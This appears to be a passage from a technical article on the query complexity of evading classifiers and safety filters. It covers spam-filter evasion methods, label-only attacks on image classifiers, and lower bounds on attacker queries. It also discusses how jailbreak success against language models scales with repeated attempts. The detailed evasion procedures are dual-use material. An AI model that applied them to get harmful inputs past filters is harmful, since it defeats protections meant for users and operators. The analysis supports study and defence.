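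Dereniowski and colleagues found two flaws in the 2008 proof. First, it sorts the queries by strength after the search and treats the verdicts in any stretch of the scale as independent. The verdicts are independent in the order the attacker receives them, but each one helps decide where the next query goes, so they are no longer independent once sorted. For example, the strongest input the attacker sent must have been refused, because an "allowed" would have made the next query stronger still. Second, the proof divides the information needed by the average information per query and takes the result as the average number of queries. That step is not valid in general, because when the search stops depends on the verdicts. Dereniowski and colleagues justified it with Wald's identity, a theorem about sums that stop at a random time. The algorithm itself was sound.

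### When the chance of refusal rises gradually

A real filter is unlikely to have the same error rate for every input. It might compute a risk score with some randomness and refuse whenever the score is above a cutoff. It would then nearly always allow weak inputs and refuse strong ones, with the chance of refusal rising gradually in between. *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* (2026) uses the same mechanism to estimate the median of a random quantity from yes-or-no answers about whether it falls below a chosen threshold. An attacker who could see the noisy score would learn more from each query, because reducing a noisy number to a yes-or-no answer loses information, as *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) notes.

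Karp and Kleinberg introduced this version of the problem in 2007. They imagined a row of n coins, each at least as likely to land heads as the one before. The searcher doesn't know the probabilities but can flip any coin at any time, and has to find where the chance of heads crosses a target τ. In the filter problem, each coin stands for a strength and heads stands for a refusal. Finding the exact crossing may be practically impossible, because neighbouring strengths can have almost the same refusal rate, so the searcher only has to find two neighbouring coins whose range of probabilities overlaps the band from τ − ε to τ + ε. Gretta and Price compare the search to finding the dose of a poison that kills half a population.

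The fixed error rate is a special case where every coin's probability is either 1/2 − ε or 1/2 + ε. Gradual filters are therefore at least as hard to search in the worst case, and Gretta and Price proved that they are at most slightly harder. For a target of one half, their algorithm needs about log₂ n / (1 − H(1/2 − ε)) queries, plus smaller terms for confidence. To find one of a million strengths that the filter refuses between 40% and 60% of the time, an attacker needs about 686 queries before those extra terms. Narrowing the range to between 45% and 55% raises the number to about 2,760.

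The attacker may prefer an input that gets through four times out of five, a refusal rate of 20%. For a target refusal rate τ away from 50%, the number of queries needed is roughly proportional to τ(1 − τ) / ε², where ε is the tolerance. Finding an input with a 20% refusal rate, to within five percentage points, takes about 1,750 queries, compared with 2,760 for a 50% rate at the same tolerance.

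The Bayesian method needs a change to work on a gradual filter. When the error rate is fixed, the true limit gains weight on average with every query and eventually outweighs the others. But a gradual filter has refusal rates close to the target at many strengths near the crossing, so the search can keep moving among them without any one outweighing the rest.

Gretta and Price used this wandering. The probability that the algorithm assigns to the crossing point starts at about 1/n and can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can rise by at most about log₂ n bits. Each query outside the target band adds at least the capacity on average, while a query inside it may subtract up to five times the capacity. A search slightly longer than log₂ n divided by the capacity must therefore have made some share of its queries inside the band, because otherwise the gains would exceed log₂ n. The searcher sorts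 the positions visited, picks a few at regular intervals, and runs a short second search to find a good one.

Karp and Kleinberg had already given two algorithms whose number of queries is proportional to log n / ε², without the extra log log n factor that repetition requires. Gretta and Price found the constants so large that both algorithms need more queries than plain repetition at any realistic n. By their estimate, the better of the two needs fewer queries than repetition only when n has more than 100 billion digits.

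They also tested the methods in simulation with ε = 0.1, on problems that included sharp jumps and a gradual ramp. They used their own search algorithm to find how many samples each method needed for an 85% success rate, treating each complete run of a method as one noisy query. Their algorithm beat repetition above about 1,000 positions, and at a billion positions repetition needed 2.3 times as many samples. Repetition beat both of the 2007 algorithms, one of which needed more than 2.9 million samples for 1,000 positions, while the other methods needed fewer than 6,000. In practice, an attacker who simply repeats every query needs about twice as many samples, so a defender should not count on a poor algorithm to hold attackers back.

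The new algorithm still has weaknesses. It spent 28% of its samples on the second stage, although that stage's share is negligible in theory. It also uses more queries than necessary on an easy filter, for example when the refusal rate jumps from 10% to 90% at the limit but the attacker has set ε = 0.05.

The model also assumes that refusal rates stay the same during the search, which a filter update would break. *Lightweight Protocols for Distributed Private Quantile Estimation* (2025) studies a mild form of this problem. Its algorithm searches for a median by asking each person in a group at most one question, so the probabilities shift as people leave the pool. The paper shows that they never shift very far and that the search still succeeds with a slightly larger error. A search should also tolerate a filter that drifts slowly, but not one that its operator replaces halfway through.

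### When the candidates have no order

When the inputs have no order, the number of extra queries that noise requires depends on what the attacker wants to know. *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2026) considers n hidden yes-or-no values. Each query returns one of them, flipped with probability p. For an attacker, each value could be whether the filter's rule allows one of n unrelated inputs.

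Checking whether the rule allows any of n inputs takes a number of queries proportional to n, with or without noise. Suppose there are a million inputs and each verdict is wrong with probability p = 0.1. The attacker sends each input repeatedly, drops it as soon as refusals outnumber "allowed" verdicts by one, and accepts it if "allowed" verdicts outnumber refusals by eight. An input that the rule refuses takes 1.25 queries on average, so the whole list takes about 1.25 million. If the rule allows exactly one input, the attacker has an 11% chance of dropping it by mistake and about a 2% chance of accepting any of the inputs that the rule refuses.

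Counting the allowed inputs is harder and takes a number of queries proportional to n log n. A single mistake makes the count wrong, so the attacker has to be almost sure about every input. Repeating each query until one verdict leads by eight takes ten queries per input on average, or 10 million in total, and leaves about a 2% chance of a mistake somewhere in the list. Identifying every allowed input is at least as hard as counting them. In this example, random errors add a quarter to the number of queries needed for evasion and multiply the number needed for identification by ten.

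Gu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of queries needed to answer any yes-or-no question about the hidden values. The bound is a constant times I log I, where I is the average number of values that would change the answer if flipped on their own. If the question is whether the number of allowed inputs is odd, flipping any value changes the answer, so I equals n and the bound grows as n log n. If the question is whether the rule allows any input at all, I is close to zero, because most possible lists contain many allowed inputs and flipping one value doesn't change the answer. The bound is then uninformative, which is appropriate because noise makes this question hardly any harder. The theorem doesn't give the constant, so it shows how the number of queries grows but can't be used to calculate that number.

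Finding a single allowed input with few queries depends on dropping unpromising inputs early. An earlier result by Reischuk and Schmeltz, which Gu and colleagues cite, implies that an attacker who fixes all the queries in advance needs a multiple of n log n queries to find even one allowed input.

Many filters have no single scale, but their inputs are still related to one another. Nowak's analysis covers these filters as long as some queries split the remaining candidate rules fairly evenly, which is possible without any overall order. Suppose the attacker has one input that the filter allows and one that it refuses, and can change the first into the second in small steps. Every candidate rule has its boundary somewhere along the way. If each step crosses only one boundary, then at some point half of the candidates would allow the input and half would refuse it. The attacker can query that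 point, reweight the candidates and repeat, much as on a single scale. Nowak proves that under suitable conditions the number of queries stays proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, even when the verdicts are noisy.

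## The 2005 spam filter: evading a classifier with many features

When inputs lie on a single scale, an attacker only has to choose how strong an input to send. Most filters weigh many features, such as which words an email contains, so the attacker also has to choose what to change. A spammer with a 200-word message can remove any of those words or add any of thousands of others, and learning whether the filter blocks one version tells the spammer little about most of the others.

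Lowd and Meek treated this as a search for the cheapest change. A spammer has an ideal message that makes the best sales pitch, but the filter refuses it. Removing, disguising or adding a word weakens the pitch, so each change has a cost. If x* is the ideal message, the cost of sending x instead is

a(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁*| + a₂|x₂ − x₂*| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙ*|,

where xᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. Removing the product's name would probably cost more than removing most other words. The attacker wants the cheapest message that the filter allows, and learns only whether the filter blocks or delivers each test message.

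The attacker starts with an allowed message, which might be an ordinary email from a friend. If all messages were equally useful to the attacker, this one would be enough, and the attack would need no queries. The attacker uses all the queries to find an allowed message closer to the ideal one.

Some filters are easy to evade. Suppose a filter refuses a message only if it contains "prize", contains "claim" and does not contain "invoice". The attacker takes a refused message and changes one feature at a time, restoring each before trying the next. Every change that gets the message through reveals one of the conditions, so the attacker can learn the whole rule of such a filter in n queries, where n is the number of features. The attacker then breaks the easiest condition.

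### Measuring the weights of a linear filter

Many spam filters are linear, meaning they refuse a message if the weighted sum of its features exceeds a limit. When the features can take any numerical value, an attacker can measure the weights with a series of one-dimensional searches.

Suppose the filter computes 4a + b − 2c and refuses any input with a total above 10. The attacker knows neither the weights nor the limit, and proceeds as follows:

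1. Start from the refused input and change its features one at a time to match the allowed input. At some point the verdict changes, so the last feature changed must have a weight other than zero. Suppose it is a.
2. Use binary search on a to find an input that is only just allowed. Then raise a by one unit, which puts the total 4 points above the limit.
3. From there, change each of the other features until the filter allows the input. This takes a fall of 4 units in b or a rise of 2 units in c. So b has a quarter of a's weight, while c has half of it, with the opposite sign.

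In the third step, the attacker doesn't know how far to go, so they make each move twice as long as the last until the verdict changes, then use binary search to find the exact point. The number of queries per feature grows only logarithmically with the precision and the ratio between the weights.

Once the attacker knows the weights, the lowest-cost change involves a single feature. If the ideal input totals 20, the attacker has to remove 10 points, by lowering a by 2.5, lowering b by 10 or raising c by 5. If every unit has the same cost, changing a is best. If a unit of a costs five times as much as a unit of the others, changing c is best. Combining changes never lowers the cost, because every point can come from the feature with the best ratio of weight to cost. The attacker then searches once more along that feature to find how far to move it. Lowd and Meek prove that this method gets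 within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost, using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the number of features.

### Why words are harder to measure

In most spam filters, a feature records only whether a word is present, so the attacker can't adjust it gradually. The attacker can get direct evidence about a word's weight only from a pair of messages that differ in that word alone and get opposite verdicts. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness, because it shows whether the word counts for or against the message.

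The attacker can usually find one such pair quickly by changing the spam message into the legitimate one, word by word, until the verdict changes. Lowd and Meek allow one query for each step. Because the first and last messages have opposite verdicts, binary search would find a change among 500 steps in nine queries.

Finding a pair for a particular word can be far harder. Suppose five words have weights of 6, 9, 13, 20 and 31, a sixth has a weight of 0.5, and the filter refuses any message that scores above 39. The sixth word affects the verdict only when the others add up to exactly 39. Only one of their 32 combinations, 6 + 13 + 20, does so, and each further word doubles the number of combinations. Even an attacker who knew the weights would have to find numbers that add up to a given total, which is known to be a hard problem. Lowd and Meek use this problem to prove that deciding whether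 a word has a sign witness is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

If every change counts equally, the attacker can still get close to the minimum number of changes without knowing these signs. The attacker starts from the allowed message and lists every way it differs from the ideal one. The attacker then undoes single changes, or replaces two changes with one, wherever the filter still allows the result. When neither step works any longer, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

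To see why, suppose the ideal message scores 10 points above the limit and two changes worth 5 points each would get it through. The attacker's current message has five other changes. All five are needed, so any four take off less than 10 points in total. The two weakest therefore take off less than 5 together, and the search can continue by replacing both with a single 5-point change. It can stop at three changes if each takes off 3.4 points, because any two of them take off 6.8, which is more than a single 5-point change can replace.

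Lowd and Meek proved this guarantee only for a spammer who minds every word change equally, so it doesn't cover one who minds losing some words much more than others.

### The experiment on Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages, which recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. The messages yielded almost 290,000 features. One filter used naive Bayes, a simple statistical method common in spam filtering, and the other used maximum entropy, which is more common in other kinds of text classification. Lowd and Meek set the limits so that each filter refused 10% of the legitimate test email, though they thought inconsistent labelling inflated that error rate. A filter that refused less legitimate email should be easier to evade, because the spammer would have fewer points to take off a message's score.

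The simulated spammer didn't know all 290,000 features and could change only words from one of three lists: 23,000 words from an English dictionary, the 1,000 English words most common in the training messages, or 1,000 English words picked at random from the filter's features. Adding or disguising a word counted as one change. For each filter and list, Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times, each time starting from one spam message and one legitimate message.

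Trying every replacement of two changes with one would have been too slow. With 50 changes and 23,000 words to choose from, it would take about 28 million queries. Lowd and Meek instead grouped the changes into pairs and tested only those, which cuts the number to about 570,000. This preserves the guarantee because at least one pair must be no better than average. The attack also kept a record of failed replacements and never tried them again.

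| Filter | Word list | Changes, median | Cost relative to minimum, median | Queries, median | Queries, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
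| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In the worst run, the message needed 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, well below the theoretical limit of twice the minimum. A dictionary 23 times as long as the short lists needed only 10 to 13 times as many queries and gave slightly better messages. Naive Bayes was harder to evade because it had fewer large weights, so the spammer had to make and test more changes.

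These figures exclude runs in which the attack could not start. In 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy, swapping words in the message body never changed the verdict, because other features decided it. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could probably get around this by editing the subject line or starting again with a different pair of messages.

On their conference poster, Lowd and Meek called the number of queries reasonable and suggested sending them in parallel. Whether a spammer can send 261,000 test messages depends on the email service's limits. But at every stage the attack has a message that the filter allows, and it uses most of its queries to improve that message. A spammer who would accept 50 changed words could often stop much earlier. Lowd and Meek also expected that knowledge of spam filtering would significantly reduce the number of queries,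 since they had designed the method to be easy to analyze.

They left open whether the attack would work on a filter that sometimes gives wrong verdicts. If 10% of verdicts were wrong at random, an attacker could repeat each query until one verdict had come up seven more times than the other, which would increase a search of 9,000 queries to about 79,000.

### One input for every filter still possible

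An attacker doesn't need to measure every weight to evade a filter. In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) searched directly for an input that would pass with little modification, and they covered a much wider range of filters.

The method needs either the refused inputs or the allowed inputs to form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays inside the set. With a linear filter, both sets are convex. If a filter learns what normal network traffic looks like and refuses everything outside a sphere around it, the allowed set is convex. If a filter refuses an input only when several linear rules all flag it, the refused set is convex.

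After some queries, many filters may still fit all the verdicts. Let F be the set of these filters. For each filter f in F, let G(f) be the set of inputs that f allows at a cost of at most 1 + ε times the minimum for f, where ε is the attacker's tolerance. The attacker can stop as soon as at least one input belongs to G(f) for every f in F:

⋂ G(f) ≠ ∅, taken over all f in F.

Suppose two filters are still possible and the tolerance is 10%. The minimum cost of an allowed input is 10 under one filter and 20 under the other. An input that suits the first filter can cost at most 11, but the second filter refuses every input that costs less than 20, so the attacker needs another query. If the minimum costs were 10 and 10.5, a single input costing 10.5 might be allowed by both filters and be within the tolerance for each. The attacker could then use it without learning which filter was in place.

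Nelson and colleagues cite a result by Rademacher and Goyal that learning the whole boundary of a convex set can take a number of queries exponential in the number of features. An attacker needs far fewer queries to find one input outside the set that differs little from the original message, if the difference is measured by the weighted sum of changes that Lowd and Meek used.

### The search with 1,000 features

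Suppose the set of refused inputs is convex. With two features, the inputs whose total change from the ideal input is at most C form a diamond around it, and with three they form an octahedron. With D features the shape has 2D corners, each of which raises or lowers a single feature. If the filter refuses all the corners, it also refuses everything between them, because the refused set is convex, so every allowed input has a total change of more than C. If it allows any corner, the attacker has an input with a total change of C.

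The attacker can therefore run a binary search on the cost, testing the corners at each step. Nelson and colleagues call this a multi-line search because it searches along 2D lines at once. As soon as the filter allows one corner, the attacker skips the rest and tries a lower cost. The attacker also drops every direction where the filter just refused an input, because convexity guarantees that it would also refuse any lower-cost input in that direction.

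Let D be 1,000, and suppose the allowed input that the attacker starts with costs 1,000 times as much as the largest cost known to be too low. The attacker will accept a cost 10% above the minimum. The number of binary search steps is

L = ⌈log₂(log₂ 1,000 / log₂ 1.1)⌉ = ⌈log₂ 72.5⌉ = 7.

Each step tests up to 2,000 corners, so the search needs at most 14,000 queries. If the filter is linear, the allowed input shows which way to move each feature. This halves the number of directions to test and lowers the maximum to 7,000 queries.

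Nelson and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer than max(D, L) queries, which is 1,000 here. To rule out an allowed input closer to the attacker's ideal one, the refused queries have to surround that ideal. With two features, two refused points only define a line, and a closer allowed input could lie just to one side of it. Similarly, D points are too few to enclose anything in D dimensions. L is the minimum number of queries for searching a single scale.

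A second version of the search has a better worst case when L is large. It runs about √L steps of binary search along one direction, then tests the remaining directions at the lower bound it has found. Either the filter refuses all of these inputs and the range shrinks by √L steps at once, or it allows one and the attacker can drop at least one direction. The search needs at most L + √L·D queries, up to a constant factor. In the example, the second version saves nothing, because its exact bound is 14,007 queries. With a tolerance of 0.02%, L rises to 16, and the bound is 18,016 queries, compared with 32,000 for the first version.

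An attacker with no allowed input can find one by testing the corners at rapidly rising costs, such as 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 times the starting cost. With 1,000 features, each round takes at most 2,000 queries. If the spammer won't change a feature, such as the link to a shop, the search leaves out that feature's two directions.

Each of these queries is the ideal message with one feature changed. Nelson and colleagues point out that this makes the attacker's intentions much easier to infer, but they ignored the problem because they wanted to know the fewest queries an attack could need.

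### When the count becomes exponential

The diamond shape has only 2D corners, which is why the count grows in proportion to the number of features. If the attacker measures cost by straight-line distance, inputs of equal cost form a sphere, which has no corners. Each refused query then accounts for only a small cap of the sphere, and the number of caps needed to cover it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Nelson and colleagues prove that when the refused set is convex, any method needs at least

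α^((D − 2)/2) queries, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1),

in the worst case. At a tolerance of 10%, α is 5.76. The table compares the two ways of measuring cost, with L = 7.

| Features | Sum of changes: lower bound | Sum of changes: enough | Straight-line distance: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 140 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 280 | 7 million |
| 100 | 100 | 1,400 | 10^37 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 14,000 | 10^379 |

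The two cases use the same filter and differ only in how the attacker measures distance. A defender can't choose that measure, so the exponential bound doesn't protect against a spammer who counts changed words. The bound also depends heavily on how much distance the attacker will accept. With 1,000 features, it is about 10^62 queries for an attacker who accepts twice the minimum distance, but only about 150 for one who accepts ten times the minimum. Testing features one at a time, as the multi-line search does, is guaranteed to get within √1,000, or about 32, times the minimum distance.

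When the allowed set is convex instead, testing the diamond's corners doesn't work, because the set may touch the diamond only between them. Nelson and colleagues use a random walk to sample points from the allowed set, cut the set through its middle, keep the part closer to the ideal input and repeat. With D features, the number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, which is polynomial but comes to 10¹⁵ for 1,000 features before constants and logarithms. An attacker who doesn't know which set is convex can run both searches.

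For features that are either present or absent, the number of changes needed can matter more than the number of features. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, studied monotone models, in which increasing a feature can push the verdict in only one direction. They wanted the nearest input with the opposite verdict. Trying every way to change three of 23,000 words would take about 2 trillion queries. Their algorithm needs

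S^O(Δ) · log d

queries, where d is the number of features, Δ is the number of changes needed and S is the model's sensitivity, which measures how readily small changes flip its verdict. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Adding thousands of irrelevant words to a filter's vocabulary would therefore hardly slow this attacker, while a filter that forced the attacker to make more changes would slow it exponentially. Lowd and Meek's spammer avoids that exponential growth by settling for twice the minimum number of changes, and by attacking only linear filters.

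### Image classifiers in 2026

Researchers who attack image classifiers often measure the size of an alteration by the largest change to any single input value. For that measure, Nelson and colleagues' worst-case bound is also exponential. With 1,000 features and a tolerance of 10%, it exceeds 10^168 queries. Yet actual image classifiers, which have far more features, often fail after a few dozen queries.

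*Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that use only the label a classifier gives each image. The main test attacked ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on 200 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Each photograph has about 150,000 input values, and the attack could change each value by at most 5% of its range. Any wrong label counted as a success, so the correct label corresponds to a refusal and every other label to an allowed verdict.

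Their best method succeeded on 55% of the images within 50 queries and on 97.5% within 1,000. Successful attacks within the 1,000-query cap took a median of 36 queries. Six other methods in the same test succeeded on between 18.5% and 93.5% of the images within 1,000 queries, so a defender who tested a classifier with only one of them could have badly overestimated its resistance. On four commercial image-labelling services, with the same limit on changes to the images, their best method succeeded on 75% to 100% of the images, with medians of 21 to 23 queries.

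These counts don't contradict the exponential bound, which applies to the hardest filter in a family and to an attacker who insists on nearly the smallest possible change. The image attacker accepts any change within a fixed limit. A photograph also looks the same to a person after small changes to every pixel value, whereas changing every word of a sales pitch would destroy it. The figure of 36 queries is therefore a poor guide to how many queries a text filter would withstand.

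Training an image classifier on manipulated images can make it much harder to fool. Liu and colleagues also attacked models trained this way. Within 1,000 queries, their method succeeded on about half of the ImageNet images and about a fifth of those from CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures. For some of the remaining images, there may be no permitted change that fools the model, however many queries the attacker makes.

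## An unknown trained classifier: how much each verdict can raise the odds

The attacks on spam filters rely on the filter's rule having a simple form, such as a weighted sum or a convex set of refused inputs. A neural network trained on millions of examples rarely has one. But whatever rule the filter uses, an attacker with N verdicts can end up with at most 2^N different plans. Głuch and Urbanke used this to prove a lower bound on the number of queries. The bound depends mainly on the blind success rate β, the chance that the best plan the attacker can make before seeing any verdict works.

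### What counts as a successful attack

Głuch and Urbanke consider a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes and an attacker who may change each input by up to a fixed distance. The classifier's adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which such a change can produce a wrong label. An attacker who knew the classifier completely could fool it on all of these inputs.

An attacker without full knowledge of the classifier first sends queries, then commits to a plan for changing each possible input. The attack succeeds if the plan fools the classifier on at least half as many inputs as full knowledge would allow. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker succeed for 99% of the training sets the classifier might have been trained on. Głuch and Urbanke separated the queries from the attack because attackers in experiments had used the verdicts to train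 a copy of the target, then planned their attacks on the copy.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, use a stricter definition. Their "perfect" attacker must find a successful change for every input that has one, and the number of queries may grow with the number of inputs. They also show that, for certain families of classifiers, if a perfect attacker needs few queries, the defender can use a modest number of examples to train a classifier that resists small changes.

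To get a single harmful input past a filter, an attacker only needs to send one particular input. Then β is the chance that the best such input gets through, and the same bound applies.

### Why a verdict can at most double the chance

The proof takes four steps:

1. Before any verdict, the best plan works with probability β, so no fixed plan works with a higher probability.
2. After N verdicts there are at most 2^N possible transcripts, each leading to one plan.
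3. For the attacker to succeed with a given transcript, the filter must produce that transcript and the plan must work on that filter. The chance of both is at most the chance that the plan works, which is at most β.
4. Adding up all the transcripts gives a total chance of success of at most 2^N · β.

Rearranged, this says that

N ≥ log₂(success / β).

If β is one in a million, an attacker who wants a 50% chance of success needs at least 19 verdicts. Randomizing doesn't help, because a randomized attacker is a mixture of deterministic ones, and the bound applies to each of them.

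Binary search reaches the bound exactly. With 1,048,576 equally likely limits, a blind guess is right with probability 1/2^20, and a guess made after 20 verdicts is certain to be right.

A verdict can double the attacker's chance of success even when it is nearly predictable. If the first query has a 99% chance of refusal, its verdict provides only 0.081 bits of information on average. But the attacker can guess one limit after a refusal and a different one after an "allowed", which raises the chance of being right from 1 in 1,048,576 to 2 in 1,048,576.

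The average number of bits leaked can therefore be a poor guide to an attacker's chances. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) compare two leaks of an 80-bit secret. The first reveals the whole secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise, which averages 10.2 bits. The second always reveals the first 11 bits. The second leaks slightly more on average, but it leaves an attacker only a one in 2^69 chance of guessing the secret, while the first lets an attacker guess it at least one time in eight.

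### The bound when some verdicts are wrong

Issa and colleagues instead measure a leak by how much it can multiply the chance of guessing anything about the secret. They call this maximal leakage, and a leak of ℓ bits multiplies the chance by at most 2^ℓ. The multiplier for one verdict is the sum, over the two possible answers, of the highest probability that any filter would give that answer. If verdicts are always right, both probabilities are 1 and the multiplier is 2. If each verdict is wrong with probability p, where p is below one half, both are 1 − p and the multiplier is 2(1 − p).

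*A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) proves that the total leakage from successive answers is at most the sum of their individual leakages, even when each question depends on earlier answers. It studies analysts who reuse the same test data, such as entrants in a machine learning competition who repeatedly submit models and see their scores. If a fixed analysis goes wrong with probability β, an adaptive one goes wrong with probability at most β times the number of possible sequences of results. N yes-or-no results have at most 2^N possible sequences, which gives the doubling bound.

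Neither paper discusses safety filters, but together they imply that, for an attacker with N noisy verdicts,

success ≤ β · (2(1 − p))^N.

This also follows directly from the four-step proof. Whatever the filter's rule is, each verdict in a given transcript has a probability of either p or 1 − p, so the whole transcript has a probability of at most (1 − p)^N. Each of the 2^N transcripts therefore contributes at most β · (1 − p)^N to the chance of success.

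At p = 0.1, each verdict multiplies the attacker's chance of success by at most 1.8. An attacker with β at one in a million then needs at least 23 verdicts for a 50% chance of success, compared with 19 at p = 0. The minimum rises to 39 at p = 0.3 and 138 at p = 0.45. Success here means finding an input that the filter's rule allows, not one that gets through because a verdict was wrong.

Sometimes the noisy bound is exact. Suppose a filter blocks or allows each of ten phrases with equal probability, and the attacker has to identify all the blocked ones. A blind guess is right one time in 1,024. After one query per phrase at p = 0.1, the attacker is right if all ten verdicts are correct. The probability of that is 0.9^10, or 35%, which equals the bound.

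The bound is far too low for an attacker who wants to be nearly certain. The channel-capacity calculation gives about 2,760 queries to reliably find one of a million limits at p = 0.45, compared with the bound's 138 for a 50% chance. Issa and colleagues explain that capacity covers only what someone can reliably reconstruct from the answers, while maximal leakage also covers lucky guesses.

### Retrying without learning anything

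An attacker can also ignore what the verdicts reveal about the filter and keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability β, the first success takes 1/β attempts on average. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that the attacker needs about ln(1/η) / β attempts for the probability that they all fail to be at most η. At β = 10⁻⁴, a 90% chance of success takes about 23,000 attempts, while the doubling bound requires only 14 verdicts.

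| Blind success rate β | Doubling bound | Doubling bound, 10% of verdicts wrong | Independent retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 8 | 230 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | 16 | 23,000 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 24 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 40 | 47 | 2.3 trillion |

All figures in the table are for a 90% chance of success. A real attacker falls somewhere between the second column and the last, depending on how much the verdict on one input reveals about others.

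In some cases a verdict reveals nothing about other inputs. Srivastava studied testers searching for rare inputs that make a model misbehave, which is much the same problem an attacker faces. In the proof, a random function determines which inputs are dangerous, so each new input is dangerous with probability ε whatever the earlier answers were. A tester who makes m queries therefore finds a dangerous input with probability at most mε, even when choosing each query based on the earlier answers.

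An attacker who sends only inputs that would serve their purpose if allowed is in a similar position, even if the filter has plenty of structure. The first "allowed" verdict ends the search, so every verdict before it is a refusal. The attacker could therefore have written the whole list of queries in advance, and the chance that any of N queries succeeds is at most N · β. At β = 10⁻⁴, a 90% chance of success takes at least 9,000 queries, however the attacker chooses them.

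To do better, the attacker has to send probes, inputs that wouldn't achieve the goal even if allowed but whose verdicts reveal something about the rule. In the search for a hidden limit, the probes are inputs weaker than the attacker needs. The search continues after either verdict, so each probe can double the number of possible transcripts.

### Why an average over many prompts falls more slowly

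If attempts are independent, the chance that all k fail is (1 − β)^k, which falls exponentially. Researchers who test language models usually report an average over many prompts, which often falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined records of repeated attempts to get 159 harmful prompts past several leading models. The failure rate for each prompt fell exponentially, but for most of the models the average followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divided it by the same factor.

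This is because prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose a third of the prompts succeed on 10% of attempts, a third on 1% and a third on 0.1%. The table shows the chance that every attempt has failed.

| Attempts | 10% prompts | 1% prompts | 0.1% prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 0.0015% |

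Easy prompts soon add little to the average failure rate, which then depends on the harder ones. The average keeps following a power law only if there are always even harder prompts, in the right proportions. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1).

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the share of prompts with a success rate below x is proportional to x^b for small x, the average failure rate after k attempts is proportional to k^−b for large k. Under mild conditions, a power law in the average also implies this pattern among the hardest prompts. One small model in their data was an exception because every prompt eventually got through. With no tail of very hard prompts, its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

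Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent b isn't constant. In tests on small open models, it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Biroli explains this by proposing that difficulty is log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the success rates follow a bell curve, which contains fewer extremely hard prompts than a power law requires. A log-normal model fitted to results from up to 100 attempts predicted the results at 10,000 attempts more accurately than a fixed power law did.

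Earlier researchers had also seen the curve become exponential after very many attempts. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test prompts. Once the hardest prompt accounts for nearly all of the average, the average falls exponentially, as in the last row of the table. The curve also became exponential sooner for smaller random subsets of the prompts, which fits this explanation.

An attacker with a specific request in mind faces that request's β, which may be hundreds of times higher or lower than the average. If any of several requests would do, the attacker can concentrate on the easiest.

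### Two classifiers with many possible boundaries

The doubling argument gives a useful lower bound only if β is provably tiny. This is possible when the training process could have produced many different classifiers that require different attacks. Głuch and Urbanke work out two examples.

The first example is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The task is to tell apart points on two parallel lines of length m, with about m training examples scattered at random along each. Where one line has a gap in its examples and the other has an example just opposite, the classifier mislabels points in the gap. A verdict about one stretch of line gives no information about gaps far away. A fixed plan therefore works only if it happens to match the gaps along the whole length, and the chance of that falls exponentially with m. The attacker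 needs a number of queries proportional to m.

If the classifier instead separates the lines with a single straight boundary, Głuch and Urbanke expect two binary searches to be enough. Each search finds one point on the boundary, and two points determine it, so the number of queries doesn't depend on m. Attacks would fail against a support vector machine, because it places the boundary midway between the classes, where no change of the permitted size would reach it.

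The second example is a small neural network with a quadratic activation function, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. It has to tell which of two concentric spheres in d dimensions a point lies on. The task is the same in every direction, so the ellipsoid's orientation is random and the attacker has to discover it. Głuch and Urbanke could not analyze the network's real errors, so they replaced them with a single cap, a round patch covering 1% of one of the spheres. Finding the cap takes a number of queries proportional to d, and the attacker can send them all at once. It sends random points, averages the ones the classifier gets wrong, and shifts every input towards that average.

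| Case | Queries | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, two lines in the plane | at least order m | proved |
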